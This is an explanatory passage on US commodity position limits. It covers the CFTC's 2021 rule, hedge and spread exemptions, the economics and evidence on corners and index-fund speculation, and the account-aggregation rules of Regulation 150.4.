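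Under this narrow test, a corn swap that differs by two days from the futures contract doesn't count, even though it carries almost the same price risk. A trader could use such a swap to go beyond the limit, but can't use it to offset an excessive futures position. If a speculator is long 1,500 corn contracts in the spot month and short the equivalent of 300 through such a swap, the swap does not bring the position down to 1,200, so the speculator is still over the limit. A broad definition would cover more positions but would also allow more of this netting.

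Private agreements to buy the physical commodity later are not swaps, so a deal like the Hunts' with Philipp Brothers would still fall outside the federal limits.

### What makes a position a hedge

A bona fide hedge may exceed the federal limit by any amount that the business risk justifies. Under the 2021 rule, the hedge must substitute for a purchase or sale that the firm has made or will make in the physical market. It must also be an economically appropriate way to reduce a price risk in running a business, and it must arise from a possible change in the value of the firm's current or expected assets, liabilities or services.

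Suppose a grain company has 30 million bushels of corn in store as the spot month begins and has not yet sold any of it. It sells 6,000 corn futures contracts, five times the speculative limit. If corn falls by 20 cents a bushel, the company's $6 million gain on the futures offsets the fall in the value of its grain. The position is lawful because it substitutes for later sales of the grain, reduces a business risk and arises from the value of the grain the company owns.

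Now suppose the company has already sold 10 million of those bushels at a fixed price for later delivery. It no longer loses money on them if the market price falls, so its net exposure is 20 million bushels, or 4,000 contracts. Until 2021, the CFTC generally made firms hedge on this net basis. The new rule usually lets them count the gross amount, so the company may keep all 6,000 contracts, provided it has measured its risk this way consistently and isn't trying to evade the limit. The additional 2,000 contracts would earn $2 million from the same 20-cent fall, with no loss on grain to offset the gain, so they affect the company's profit in the same way as a speculative bet.

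The CFTC lists hedges that need no federal approval, including hedges of inventories, fixed-price purchases and sales, unsold production and a processor's expected needs. The 2021 rule added several more, among them hedges of services, royalties and "anticipated merchandising", where a merchant expects to buy and resell a commodity but has not yet done either. Industry had long wanted broader exemptions. *CFTC moving to amend position limits rule, sources say* describes an earlier set of amendments as an attempt to ease the industry's concerns about hedging.

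In 1926 the Federal Trade Commission argued that hedges are self-limiting. That argument works well for the company with 30 million bushels in store, because the grain can be measured. It works less well for anticipated merchandising, where the size of the hedge depends on the merchant's forecast of its own business. The merchant must be able to demonstrate that it expects these trades, but an inspector can't verify them by measuring stored grain.

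Federal rules used to restrict hedges above the limit during the last five days of trading, when a large long position is most dangerous to the shorts. The 2021 rule dropped this restriction. A processor that needs corn may now hold a long position above the federal limit until trading ends, unless the exchange objects. Exchanges may keep their own five-day rule, and they must consider whether a trader could close the position in an orderly way.

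### Who approves a hedge that is not on the list

A firm whose hedge is not on the list can apply to the CFTC and the exchange separately, or it can send a single application to the exchange. If the exchange approves the single application, it notifies the CFTC, which has ten business days to object. If the CFTC does nothing in that time, the exemption also takes effect for the federal limit. Only the commissioners, not the agency's staff, can reject the application.

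The firm may exceed the limit during those ten days at its own risk. If the commissioners refuse, the firm has to reduce the position within a commercially reasonable time, but it has not committed a violation if it applied in good faith. A firm with a sudden need to hedge may exceed the limit first and apply within five business days. The CFTC then has two business days to review the exchange's approval.

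The agency justified this process by citing the exchanges' knowledge of their markets and ability to act quickly. A merchant that has just agreed to buy a large harvest can't wait months for a decision. But an exchange earns more when its customers trade more, so it has a reason to approve generously. Berkovitz notes that Congress created the CFTC in 1974 largely because of problems with self-regulation, including conflicts of interest. The commissioners can overrule an exchange only if a majority of them agree within two weeks.

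The CFTC also stopped requiring hedgers to file monthly reports on their physical holdings and commitments. It now relies on the information they give the exchanges, typically once a year. This saves duplicate work, but the agency has to ask to find out whether a merchant still has the grain that justified its position months earlier.

### Spreads, failing firms and natural gas

A spread can pair related commodities as well as different months. For example, a trader might sell soybeans and buy soybean meal and oil. This position earns money if processing becomes more profitable, whether soybean prices rise or fall. Common types of spread are exempt from the federal limits without an application to the CFTC, but traders need the exchange's permission to exceed its limit.

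The argument for exempting spreads is that their two sides largely cancel, but they don't always. In 1998 the Chicago Board of Trade asked for more freedom for spreads between one harvest and the next, which it said would make trading in distant months easier. The CFTC refused in 1999, saying that the two sides of such spreads had behaved like separate positions in several markets during the 1990s. The Hunts' soybean spreads, which also joined an old crop to a new one, had the same weakness.

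Another exemption lets a firm exceed the limit when it takes over the positions of a trader that is in default or bankrupt. The CFTC decides these cases one by one. Without the exemption, the limit could prevent a healthy firm from taking on a failing firm's contracts, and so cause the forced selling it is meant to make less likely.

Natural gas has the most generous treatment. The 2,000-contract limit on cash-settled gas futures applies to each exchange separately, and three exchanges listed these contracts when the rule came out. A trader could therefore hold 6,000 cash-settled futures, 2,000 equivalent swaps and 2,000 contracts with physical delivery, or 10,000 in total.

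For a trader who holds no physically delivered contracts, the cash-settled limit rises to 10,000 contracts on each of three exchanges and 10,000 in swaps, for a total of 40,000. Since 2,000 contracts may be as much as a quarter of the deliverable supply, 40,000 could be up to five times that supply.

The condition makes one kind of manipulation harder by barring the trader from holding the physical contract. The price of the physical contract determines the payment on the cash-settled ones, so a trader with many cash-settled contracts could profit by trading the physical contract aggressively in its last hours.

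### The end of the exemption for banks

Before 2021, a bank could also treat some of its financial business as hedging. Suppose a pension fund wants to profit from a rise in wheat prices and buys a swap from a bank. The bank will owe the fund money if wheat rises, so it buys wheat futures to offset that risk, which leaves it with no bet on wheat. The CFTC accepted such "risk management" positions as hedges even though neither party had any wheat, because it then defined a hedge as a position *normally* connected to the physical market.

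The futures reduce the bank's risk, but they also let the pension fund's speculative money enter the wheat futures market through the bank without being subject to the limit. If a limit exists to control the size of speculative positions, it should apply to these futures, because otherwise a speculator can avoid it by paying a bank to hold them.

The 2021 rule requires that a hedge of a physical commodity always be connected to producing, selling or using it. Existing exemptions for banks ended on January 1, 2023. A bank may still exceed the limit to cover a swap it sold to a commercial hedger, such as an airline that buys protection against rising fuel prices.

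This was the CFTC's main concession in the rule to supporters of tight limits. The agency reduced its effect by raising the limits for every farm commodity except oats, so a bank could do more of this business within the ordinary limit.

### What exchanges still set alone

The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026), a notice from May 2026, still describes the 2021 rule as the agency's position limits regime. Exchanges still set limits or accountability levels outside the spot month for the 16 newer contracts, and spot-month limits for physical commodities outside the list of 25. Those spot-month limits should normally be no more than a quarter of deliverable supply, but an exchange may propose another method to the CFTC.

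Exchanges also set limits for contracts on financial products and digital assets. In February 2026, CME Group (2026) changed the spot-month limits for futures on ether, a cryptocurrency, starting with the March contracts. It removed the limit from a version of the contract that expires before the spot-month limits begin, and introduced new accountability levels in March. It made these changes through its own rulebook, subject to the CFTC's review.

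One exchange cannot see what a trader holds on another or in private swaps, so the CFTC postponed the exchanges' duty to limit swaps and kept responsibility for the federal limits on them. A trader might also spread a large position over several exchanges and stay below the accountability level on each.

Britain has moved further toward control by exchanges. Tunstead (2026) reports in *EU lags UK on commodity position limits* that Britain has given trading venues the power to set limits, and that the German energy company RWE wants the European Union to do the same.

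## What theory and data say about whether position limits work

Supporters of position limits make two claims. The first is that limits prevent corners and squeezes when a contract is about to expire. The second is that limits keep commodity prices closer to what supply and demand justify in any month, even when no one is trying to manipulate them. Economists have worked out the reasoning behind the first claim in detail. The second depends on whether large speculative holdings distort prices, which economists still dispute.

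### When a corner pays

A corner is a form of monopoly. Craig Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, traces the monopolist's power to the cost of delivery. Shorts will pay up to that cost to buy back their contracts. If the approved warehouses hold enough grain, that cost is the ordinary price, and a large long gains nothing by holding out. If the long demands more than the warehouses hold, the shorts have to bring in grain from farther away and outbid local buyers for it. Each extra load costs more, which raises the price the shorts will pay to buy back their contracts.

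The trader then has to sell the grain that the shorts delivered, in a place that now has too much of it. Traders call this "burying the corpse". The corner pays only if the gain on the contracts exceeds the loss on the grain:

Profit = (X − Q) × price rise at expiry − Q × price fall afterward

Here X is the trader's position and Q is the part of it on which the trader takes delivery. Both price changes are measured from the competitive price, at which the trader is assumed to have bought.

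Suppose corn costs $4.00 a bushel and the warehouses hold enough for 2,000 contracts. A trader with 5,000 contracts takes delivery on 2,500 and sells the other 2,500 back to the shorts. The extra deliveries raise the expiring price by 30 cents a bushel, which earns the trader $3.75 million on the contracts sold back. The trader then sells the 12.5 million bushels of delivered corn at 15 cents below the competitive price and loses $1.875 million, leaving a net profit of $1.875 million. With only 3,000 contracts, the trader would lose $1.125 million, because just 500 contracts would be left to sell at the high price. The trader would break even with 3,750 contracts.

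A limit of a quarter of the deliverable supply, or 500 contracts, easily prevents this corner. The protection is weaker if regulators overestimate the supply. Pirrong notes that in a 1987 manipulation case, the CFTC counted wheat in Kansas City as deliverable in Chicago, although shorts would have had to bid it away from more valuable uses.

### Why the shorts don't see it coming

If the shorts knew that someone planned to corner them, they would sell only at the price they expected to pay later, and the corner would lose money. Albert Kyle's *A Theory of Futures Market Manipulations* (1984) offers an explanation of how a corner can still be profitable. Salant (1983), a discussion of Kyle's paper with the same title, describes the model as a game of incomplete information, in which some players know things that others don't.

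As Pirrong summarizes the model, one trader knows how much hedgers are selling, while everyone else sees only the combined orders of that trader and the hedgers. When hedgers sell heavily, the informed trader buys heavily, and the two sets of orders hide each other.

For example, suppose hedgers sell 1,000 contracts in a normal month and the informed trader does nothing. In a heavy month, hedgers sell 5,000 and the trader buys 4,000. Other traders see net sales of 1,000 in both months, so they can't tell from the price that a squeeze is coming. In Kyle's model, the informed trader makes money this way, and squeezes sometimes happen. A limit of 500 contracts would keep the trader far short of the position needed, without anyone having to detect the plan first.

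Pirrong's own model drops the assumption of special information about hedgers. A manipulator can hide among random orders by sometimes buying and sometimes selling. In the model, a busier market is easier to corner for a given deliverable supply because a large purchase attracts less notice. This is a reason to keep spot-month limits even in the liquid markets where the CFTC has allowed accountability levels in other months.

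These models assume that the shorts pay or deliver. Salant pointed out that the massive default on Maine potato futures in May 1976 required a different version of the theory.

### Contracts that settle in cash

The size of a position also matters in cash-settled contracts, where manipulators target the settlement price. Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, gives the example of natural gas at the Houston Ship Channel. Trades in about 1.4 million units of gas a week determine the benchmark price there, while in many delivery months the futures tied to it cover more than 75 million units. A trader with a large long position can buy gas at a loss to raise the benchmark and earn more on the futures.

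A simplified calculation shows how the incentive depends on the size of the position. Suppose each unit of gas bought raises the benchmark by k dollars, and the trader later resells the gas at the original price. A trader with futures on N units who buys q units of gas gains N × kq on the futures and loses q × kq on the gas:

Profit = kq(N − q)

The trader profits most by buying half as many units as the futures position covers, which moves the price by kN/2. If buying 100,000 units raises the price by one cent, a trader with futures on two million units would buy one million, push the price up by ten cents and make $100,000. Halving the futures position halves the price distortion, in this case to five cents, and cuts the profit by three quarters, to $25,000.

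Dutt and Harris (2005), in *Position limits for cash‐settled derivative contracts*, built a model that regulators can use to set limits on the positions traders carry into final settlement. They recommend such limits where surveillance is insufficient. Their model draws on market microstructure theory, the study of how orders move prices. They found that most of the limits then in force didn't match the model's results. This casts doubt on how regulators chose the limits, but not on the case for having them. CFTC economists later cautioned that Dutt and Harris seemed to confuse securities options with commodity contracts, so the mismatch may be weak evidence about limits on commodity futures.

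In Zhang's model, limits can sometimes benefit everyone, including the traders they restrict. Each trader who pushes the settlement price adds noise to it, which creates risk for all the others. But the model's limits apply to firms that trade the physical commodity, and US law exempts many of those firms' positions as hedges. Zhang also finds that such firms may buy more futures than they need for protection because they expect to influence the settlement price. An exemption for hedgers is therefore safe only if regulators can check how much risk a firm has.

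### The record of corners

Pirrong counted 124 corners and squeezes in the United States between 1867 and 1921, before federal limits existed. The later decline is hard to attribute to limits, because a passage he quotes from a 1923 Supreme Court decision describes corners as infrequent since 1900. Congress also outlawed manipulation in 1922, sixteen years before the first permanent federal limits.

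*Large Investors, Price Manipulation, and Limits to Arbitrage* (Allen, Litov and Mei, 2004) uses data on well-known stock and commodity corners from 1863 to 1980. It finds that corners tend to increase volatility, hurt the prices of other assets and make it very risky to bet against the manipulator, but it does not test whether position limits prevent corners.

A position limit can miss a large position, as happened in the soybean market in 1989. Ferruzzi, an Italian agricultural group, built a position in July soybean futures five times as large as the deliverable supply. Pirrong estimated how the July price normally moved with related prices, such as September futures and cash soybeans in central Illinois, and found that it departed from that pattern by too much to be chance. Before the contract expired, some barges carried soybeans up the river to Chicago while others carried them down.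 When it expired, the difference between the New Orleans and Chicago prices changed by 50 cents a bushel.

Ferruzzi's trades made up less than 1 percent of the volume in the July soybean contract, so a cap on trading would hardly have restrained it. Soybeans already had a federal position limit, but hedges are exempt, and Ferruzzi was a commercial firm that claimed to need the beans for export and processing. Pirrong argues that this case is typical, since large commercial traders carried out most of the major corners of recent decades. He also objects that a fixed limit becomes too tight or too loose as supplies change.

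Pirrong has argued since 1994 that heavy penalties after a corner would work better than limits, partly because investigators can then see what happened to prices. But he also says that court and CFTC decisions have badly weakened those penalties. In 2014, as an expert for the trade associations that had defeated the CFTC's limits in court, he conceded that preventing corners could in theory justify limits in the spot month. This concession is good evidence that the theory is widely accepted, because he was working for opponents of the rule.

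### Index funds and the prices of 2008

The second claim drew the most attention in 2008, when food and fuel prices were rising quickly. In *Testimony of Michael W. Masters* (2008), Masters, a hedge fund manager, blamed pension funds, endowments and other institutions that bought baskets of commodity futures to track an index. Their holdings had grown from $13 billion at the end of 2003 to $260 billion in March 2008, while the prices of the 25 commodities in the indexes rose by an average of 183 percent. Masters argued that these investors pushed prices up because they bought regardless of price and replaced each expiring contract with a later one instead of leaving the market.

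He compared index investors with China, whose annual demand for petroleum had risen by 920 million barrels over five years. In the same period, the investors had added futures on 848 million barrels. These figures measure different things, because China used up the additional oil every year, while the investors accumulated their contracts over the whole period and normally took no oil off the market. Someone also had to sell every contract they bought.

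Even if Masters was right about the cause, a position limit is an imperfect remedy because it caps each trader separately. A thousand funds with 500 corn contracts each would together hold 500,000, with each fund far below today's limit of 57,800. Masters wanted regulators to apply limits to the investors behind bank swaps, but he also asked Congress to bar pension funds from index investing, which would have reduced the total directly.

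Many economists rejected his explanation. Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders, two agricultural economists, argued with a coauthor in 2010 that index funds trade so predictably that other traders would profit by betting against any distortion. In a 2014 paper on farm commodities, they used daily records from one large fund, whose positions grew from under $4 billion in 2007 to $12 billion in 2011. They found that the fund had at most a small, temporary effect on prices on the days when it replaced expiring contracts. In a second paper, they found no convincing evidence that index positions predicted energy prices.

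The farm study is informative because it covers both futures and swaps and uses the fund's actual positions. But the fund had probably announced its replacement trades in advance, which gives other traders time to prepare. The study didn't test the fund's other trades, which were large enough on some days to matter. In cotton, for example, they came to 5.8 percent of average daily volume.

### The CFTC's review of the evidence

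In 2015, CFTC economists drafted a review of 244 papers connected with the agency's proposed limits. They sent it to the chairman's office that June, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2016), but it apparently never went through final review. The chairman of the House Agriculture Committee published it in *Statement on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission Position Limits Literature Review* (Conaway, 2016).

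Economists don't even agree on how to measure excessive speculation. A common measure, which Holbrook Working devised in 1960, compares speculation with what hedgers need. If hedgers have more short than long positions, speculators must be net long to balance them, and any speculators' shorts are extra:

T = 1 + speculators' shorts ÷ (hedgers' longs + hedgers' shorts)

When hedgers are net long, the formula uses speculators' longs instead. In crude oil in 2008, T was 1.41, meaning speculation was 41 percent above the minimum. This was similar to past levels in farm markets, and a high T doesn't show that prices were wrong.

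Many of the studies in the review use Granger tests, which check whether changes in one series help predict later changes in another. Bahattin Büyükşahin and Jeffrey Harris, both then at the CFTC, applied the test to crude oil futures in 2009. They found that speculators changed their positions after prices moved, not before. A government task force reached a similar preliminary view in July 2008, though it finished its draft before oil prices collapsed.

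These results are evidence against Masters, but the test can miss a real effect. Oil prices vary a lot from day to day while large positions change slowly, so a daily test may show nothing even if speculators move prices over several weeks. Kenneth Singleton of Stanford used longer intervals and found a link between investors' positions and oil prices in the years around 2008. Another paper in the review, by Ing-Haw Cheng, Andrei Kirilenko and Wei Xiong, suggests that traders behave differently in a crisis, which a test that combines calm and stressful periods can hide. A positive Granger result doesn't prove causation either, because positions and prices may both respond to the same news.

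James Hamilton and Jing Cynthia Wu studied the risk premium in crude oil futures, which is the return speculators earn for taking on hedgers' risk. They found that the average return to buyers of futures fell after 2005, which fits the idea that new investors competing to buy had bid prices up. But the risk premium is only a small part of the price, so its fall can't explain most of the price rise in 2008. In a 2015 paper they reproduced Singleton's result for oil from 2006 to 2009, but found no such effect in later years or in farm commodities.

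In an earlier paper, Hamilton attributed the rise in oil prices mainly to strong demand and stagnant production. He left open whether something else had made the later collapse faster and deeper. Both sides in the debate over position limits have cited the paper.

The evidence on grain is weaker still. In 2009, Senate investigators blamed index traders for raising wheat futures above the cash price, relying largely on interviews with commercial traders. A better explanation, from CFTC economists, is that the futures contract's storage charge was too low, which made the contract more valuable than ordinary wheat. The gap shrank after the exchange changed the contract's terms.

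The review Conaway published calls the literature inconclusive. It finds no reputable study showing that index funds caused a large and lasting price increase across commodities, but it accepts that large positions make manipulation easier and that speculation may have had a limited effect on oil prices around the financial crisis.

Most of these studies measure the effect of speculation, not of limits. Farm markets have had federal limits since 1938, so there is no modern record of how they would behave without them. Researchers outside the government also can't see individual traders' positions. The public figures sort traders by their line of business, so a grain merchant betting on the price counts as commercial and an investment fund that is hedging counts as a speculator.

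### The cost of limits

The main objection to limits is that they leave hedgers with fewer people to trade with. A CFTC advisory committee made this argument about power and gas markets, according to *CFTC Energy and Environmental Markets Advisory Committee Issues Report on 2015 Review* (Troutman Energy Report, 2016). *Bickering over position limits report* (Jim Hamilton's blog, 2016) names Pirrong as a coauthor of the majority's report.

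There is good evidence that hedgers depend on speculators. Brunetti and Büyükşahin studied five markets, including crude oil, natural gas and corn, and found that speculation generally made prices less volatile. Cheng, Kirilenko and Xiong found that financial traders cut their positions during the 2008 financial crisis, leaving commercial hedgers with more of the risk. A limit that drove out many speculators could also leave hedgers with more risk.

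It is less clear that actual limits would drive many speculators out of the market. In crude oil, the CFTC's proposed limit for all months combined was 109,200 contracts, more than five times the exchange's accountability level of 20,000. Philip Verleger, a consultant for the trade associations, claimed that the proposed rule would have raised the 2013 oil price by $15 a barrel, but he gave no calculation. He also acknowledged that the crude limit might be high enough to leave liquidity intact. If so, the limit would have added little to hedgers' costs and done little to restrain prices.

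Spot-month limits are tighter, but they may both reduce liquidity and improve it. In Pirrong's model, the possibility of a corner makes dealers wary of large orders, so ordinary traders pay more even when nobody is manipulating the market. A limit that removed the threat would lower their costs. Nobody in this debate has measured which effect is larger.

Critics also warn that limits push trading elsewhere, as happened with the Hunts' silver. The hedge fund Amaranth, which collapsed in 2006, held natural gas positions on two exchanges, NYMEX and ICE. NYMEX had no routine access to Amaranth's ICE positions, and ICE had no accountability levels. These cases support limits that cover every market where a trader can take the same position. Most of the 2021 federal limits apply across exchanges and to equivalent swaps.

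In January 2018 the European Union began to limit positions in all commodity derivatives on its trading venues, which allows a before-and-after comparison that the United States lacks. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator, reviewed the limits in 2020 and found no clear overall effect on liquidity or market abuse. But it saw problems for new and thinly traded contracts, where a limit can prevent the first few large traders from building a market. The EU has since narrowed the limits to farm commodities and the most important other contracts. ESMA's result is hard to interpret because the limits applied to all contracts at once, leaving no similar EU contracts without limits for comparison. Britain's decision to let trading venues set the limits from 2026, which Tunstead contrasts with the EU's approach, may eventually allow a better test.

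### The missing evidence on aggregation

None of these studies isolates the effect of the rules for adding accounts together. To measure it, a researcher would have to compare the same limit under stricter and looser versions of those rules, using data on who controls each account.

The theory implies that aggregation matters most near expiry. In the corn example, a trader limited to 500 contracts can't run a profitable corner, but one who controls eight accounts with separate limits can hold 4,000 contracts, which is above the break-even point.

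Outside the spot month, separate limits for funds with independent managers may also preserve liquidity. The CFTC economists expected enough buyers to remain under the proposed rule partly because these funds would not have to share a limit. A stricter aggregation rule would restrain more speculators but also remove some of those buyers.

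## 1979 to 2026: the rules on adding accounts together

In June 1979, the CFTC published a general policy on which accounts to combine, five months after an appeals court ruled that eight members of the Hunt family counted as one trader in soybeans. The court had relied on a particular set of orders, loans and reports, so other traders needed a rule they could apply to themselves in advance.

The CFTC took most of its 1979 policy from its predecessor in the Department of Agriculture. A 1957 ruling had required firms to combine the accounts in which they had a financial interest with those they controlled, and in 1968 Congress added tests for control and agreement to the statute. Neither specified how large a financial interest had to be, and traders asked whether a nominal one counted. The 1979 policy set the threshold at 10 percent, which the predecessor's staff had already been using. It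 exempted ordinary investors in a commodity pool, a fund that trades futures with many investors' money. The CFTC recounted this history when it rewrote the rule in 2016.

The policy also covered people who control another's account without formal authority. If the manager of an account "regularly follows the trading suggestions" of somebody else, that is evidence that the other person controls the account.

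Fund managers objected that the ownership test made all of a pool's outside advisers share one limit, even when they traded independently. The Managed Futures Trade Association and the Chicago Board of Trade asked for a change. In 1988 the CFTC kept the test but created an exemption for independent account controllers, managers who trade for others without taking day-to-day direction from them. It widened the exemption in 1991 and again in 1999, when it also moved the aggregation policy from its reporting rules to Regulation 150.4.

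The CFTC revised its aggregation policy in 2011, but a court struck down the new rule along with that year's position limits. The agency proposed a similar version in 2013, changed it in 2015 and adopted it unanimously in December 2016. At first the rule applied only to the nine farm commodities that then had federal limits. It has mattered to many more traders since the 2021 rule's new limits took effect, in January 2022 for futures and January 2023 for equivalent swaps, according to *Little News is Good News* (2026), a Futures Industry Association webinar presentation.

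### What makes several accounts one trader

Under Regulation 150.4, any of four links between accounts can require a trader to add them together.

A person who controls the trading in an account must count all of its positions, even without owning any of it. A manager who trades for ten clients therefore counts all ten accounts. One operator of index funds argued that it did not control their trading because the funds follow an index and leave it no discretion. The CFTC declined to make an exception.

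A person who owns 10 percent or more of an account, or of a firm that has one, must add all of the account's positions to their own. If a firm holds 250 contracts, an investor who owns 10 percent of it counts all 250, while one who owns 9 percent counts none. An option to buy shares later does not count as ownership.

People who trade under an express or implied agreement count as one trader, even if they have no business connection. The rule also adds up their ownership stakes. If two partners who act together each own 6 percent of a grain firm, together they own 12 percent and must count the firm's positions.

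**Identical strategies.** A person with holdings in several accounts or pools that follow substantially identical trading strategies must add those holdings together. This rule has no ownership threshold, and the usual exemptions do not apply. Suppose a speculator owns 8 percent of each of ten funds, and every fund is long 1,000 corn contracts under the same strategy. The speculator would count none of these contracts under the ownership test, but must count 80 from each fund, or 800 in all, under the identical-strategy rule.

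An asset managers' group warned that this rule could have absurd results. It said someone with $10,000 in each of two billion-dollar index funds might have to count everything both funds held. The CFTC replied that investors count only their own share, which in this example is $20,000.

The CFTC had earlier given index funds as an example of identical strategies, but it did not define the phrase. Better Markets, a group that favors stricter financial regulation, argued that commodity index traders all follow one explicit strategy and so trade under an implied agreement, which would make them all one trader. The rule the CFTC adopted compares only accounts in which the same person has a stake or whose trading the same person controls, so unrelated traders who follow the same index keep separate limits.

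### Ownership without control

Much of the industry thought that ownership alone should never require aggregation. CME Group and the Natural Gas Supply Association argued that the statute lets the CFTC add a firm's positions to those of an owner only if the owner controls the firm's trading. Section 4a's wording gives them some support, since it mentions control and agreement but no percentage of ownership.

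The CFTC answered that the statute also covers positions "held by" one trader for another, and that an owned firm holds its positions for its owner. It added that Congress had heard complaints about the ownership test in 1986 and did not change the law. Congress's inaction is weak evidence that it approved of the test, because the House committee said it took no position on the merits of the complaints.

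The CFTC's practical argument is better. Control depends on who gave which orders, which the agency would have to investigate separately for every group of accounts. In the Hunt case, linking eight relatives took a trial. Ownership is usually clear from a company's records. With an ownership test, the CFTC can presume that a parent and its subsidiary are one trader and leave it to the parent to show otherwise.

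The case for setting the threshold at 10 percent is weaker. Several commenters preferred 25 or 50 percent because a small shareholder can rarely tell a company how to trade. The CFTC replied, without offering measurements, that the existing figure had worked satisfactorily for decades and that nobody had shown another would work better. The exact number has mattered less since 2016, when owners above the threshold became able to avoid aggregation by showing that the other firm trades independently.

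### The exemption for independently run firms

An owner need not count another firm's positions if the two firms meet five conditions.

The first condition is that neither firm knows the other's trading decisions. Knowing the other's end-of-day position does not necessarily break this condition, as long as nobody can work out a strategy from it. Learning about a trade only because the two firms made it with each other doesn't break it either.

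The two firms must also use separately developed and independent trading systems. The CFTC defined a trading system as a process for "deciding on the timing and direction of trades". Software that only carries out orders isn't a trading system under this definition, so the firms can share an order platform if neither sees the other's trades. They can also use the same off-the-shelf trading program, as long as it doesn't allow them to coordinate indirectly.

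Trade groups wanted this condition to require separate "strategies" instead of separate systems, so that a corporate group could develop one system for all its firms. The CFTC refused because it feared that a shared system could apply similar strategies in both firms even if no information passed between them. IATP asked about several firms with one owner that buy the same algorithm and rarely intervene in its decisions. Such firms might in effect coordinate without meaning to. The identical-strategy rule covers part of this problem, because the owner would have to count its share of each firm's positions if the strategies were substantially the same.

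Written procedures must keep each firm from learning about the other's trades, and the traders must work in separate places, though these can be in the same building. Locked doors with restricted access are generally enough separation, but separate desks are not.

The firms may not share employees who control trading decisions. They may share lawyers, accountants, board members and researchers who have no say in trading. A shared analyst who recommends trades is a harder case. Since 1979, the CFTC has treated it as evidence of control if traders at one firm regularly follow the other's recommendations.

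Finally, neither firm's risk management system may reveal that firm's trades or strategy to the people who control trading at the other. A parent's risk managers may still watch a subsidiary's positions in real time. They may also order the subsidiary to reduce those positions under credit or compliance procedures set in advance.

This last condition settles the question Judge Markey raised in the Hunt case about combined reports. Under Regulation 150.4, a risk manager can compile such a report, but unlike the Hunts' reports, it can't go to the people who decide what to buy.

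To claim the exemption, the owner files a notice with the CFTC that describes the circumstances and includes a senior officer's certification that the conditions hold. The owner has to certify the other firm's compliance only as far as it knows, or should know, how that firm operates. The CFTC added this qualification because passive investors said they often couldn't find this out.

The notice takes effect immediately, though the CFTC can later ask for proof and withdraw the exemption. A buyer of a new stake has 60 days to file and can have the exemption run from the date of purchase. An owner who qualifies but forgets to file does not violate the position limit if it files within five business days of when it noticed, or should have noticed, the mistake. This grace period does not cover an owner who wrongly believed it qualified.

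### A parent and two affiliates

Suppose the limit is 600 contracts. A parent company is long 300, an affiliate in which it owns 12 percent is long 250, and another in which it owns 60 percent is long 200. The parent's total depends on the method of counting:

| Firm | Contracts held | Full aggregation | Pro rata | Independence exemption for both affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
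| 12 percent affiliate | 250 | 250 | 30 | 0 |
| 60 percent affiliate | 200 | 200 | 120 | 0 |
| **Total for the parent** | | **750** | **450** | **300** |

Under full aggregation, which is the default, the parent is 150 contracts over the limit. Neither affiliate owns or controls the other, so each counts only its own contracts and is not over the limit.

If both affiliates meet the five conditions, the parent counts 300. It needs only one exemption, though, because its total is 500 without the 12 percent affiliate and 550 without the 60 percent affiliate. But if it claims only one, the exempt affiliate must be independent of the other affiliate as well as of the parent. Otherwise the parent could direct the other affiliate and coordinate with the exempt one through it.

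Pro rata counting measures how much the parent gains or loses when the price moves. Some fund managers and energy firms wanted the CFTC to use it for all owned firms. The agency conceded that it had "theoretical merits" but rejected it, partly because share buybacks, new share issues and mergers change ownership stakes, so owners would have to recalculate constantly. It also argued that a large shareholder may influence all of a firm's trades. If the parent can tell the 60 percent affiliate what to buy, it has power over all 200 contracts, but pro rata counting would attribute only 120 to it.

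The parent's total can still be 450 under the rule if the two affiliates qualify for the exemption but follow substantially identical strategies. The parent then has to add its share of each affiliate's position, 30 and 120, to its own 300. The CFTC's concern about constant recalculation would apply here too, but the agency accepted the burden for this narrower group of cases.

A company that can't get an exemption can divide the limit among its firms. The CFTC suggested that a holding company with three subsidiaries could allow each one 30 percent of the limit. With the 600-contract limit in this example, each would get 180 contracts, leaving 60 to allow for mistakes. This works only if the parent can tell its firms what to trade. The parent in the example probably can't make the affiliate it owns 12 percent of sell, so it would have to cut its own position whenever the affiliate bought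 more. An owner with so little control has a strong claim to an exemption, but it may find it hard to learn what the affiliate holds.

### Why the CFTC dropped prior approval for majority owners

The exemption is open on the same terms to someone who owns 12 percent of another firm and someone who owns 100 percent. The CFTC's 2012 proposal, however, offered no exemption to anyone who owned more than half of the other firm.

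The 2013 proposal let majority owners apply for an exemption, but the commissioners had to approve it and had no deadline for deciding. The owner had to show that it was not required to include the firm it owned in its consolidated financial statements, which would have ruled out many ordinary subsidiaries. The owner's representatives on the firm's board had to attest that they did not control its trading. The firm's speculative positions could not exceed 20 percent of any limit, and the rest had to be hedges. With a limit of 600 contracts, the cap would have been 120, so the 60 percent affiliate in the example would have failed this test if its 200 contracts were speculative, however independently it traded.

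Companies called the procedure unworkable, and in 2015 the CFTC proposed to drop it. The agency reasoned that a person moves prices by controlling trades, and that owning most of a company does not prove such control. MidAmerican Energy, for example, described cases in which a parent owned all of another company but did not run its daily business. The CFTC also feared that a parent with no exemption might have to start monitoring and coordinating the trading of subsidiaries that had always operated separately, which would create the coordination that aggregation was supposed to prevent.

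The CFTC weakened this second argument in the same document. When critics said the ownership test would spread trading information within companies, the agency replied that the effect would be small because few firms hold positions large enough to reach a limit. If so, prior approval would also have burdened few firms, those whose trading mattered most.

Opponents of the change thought a company could multiply its limit by creating subsidiaries and then certify its own compliance. Senator Carl Levin opposed any exemption for stakes above 25 percent and wanted the CFTC to review the facts before granting any other exemption. Better Markets cited research showing that internal barriers often fail to stop private information from spreading within financial conglomerates. Another commenter quoted Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who thought it naive to expect such barriers to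 withstand the pressure for profit.

The CFTC accepted that concerns about self-certification were valid. It told its staff to watch the notices for warning signs, such as newly created subsidiaries, superficial filings, and trading that looked coordinated after a firm had filed. This monitoring was important because a majority owner that leaves a subsidiary's traders alone can, unlike a small shareholder, usually replace the managers or rewrite the procedures later. Treating the two kinds of owner alike is reasonable only if someone can detect such a change.

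### Outside managers and passive investors

The exemption for independent account controllers lets pool operators, trading advisers, banks, insurers and others exclude client positions that an independent manager trades, as long as they keep only the supervision their duty to the clients requires. If the manager is an affiliate, the two must also maintain written barriers between them, use separate trading systems and market those systems separately.

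If a pool divides its money among three such managers and each buys 500 contracts, the pool can hold 1,500 contracts in total even though the limit is 600. Each manager must still keep the contracts it controls for all its clients within 600, so a manager who buys 500 for this pool and 200 for another client is over the limit.

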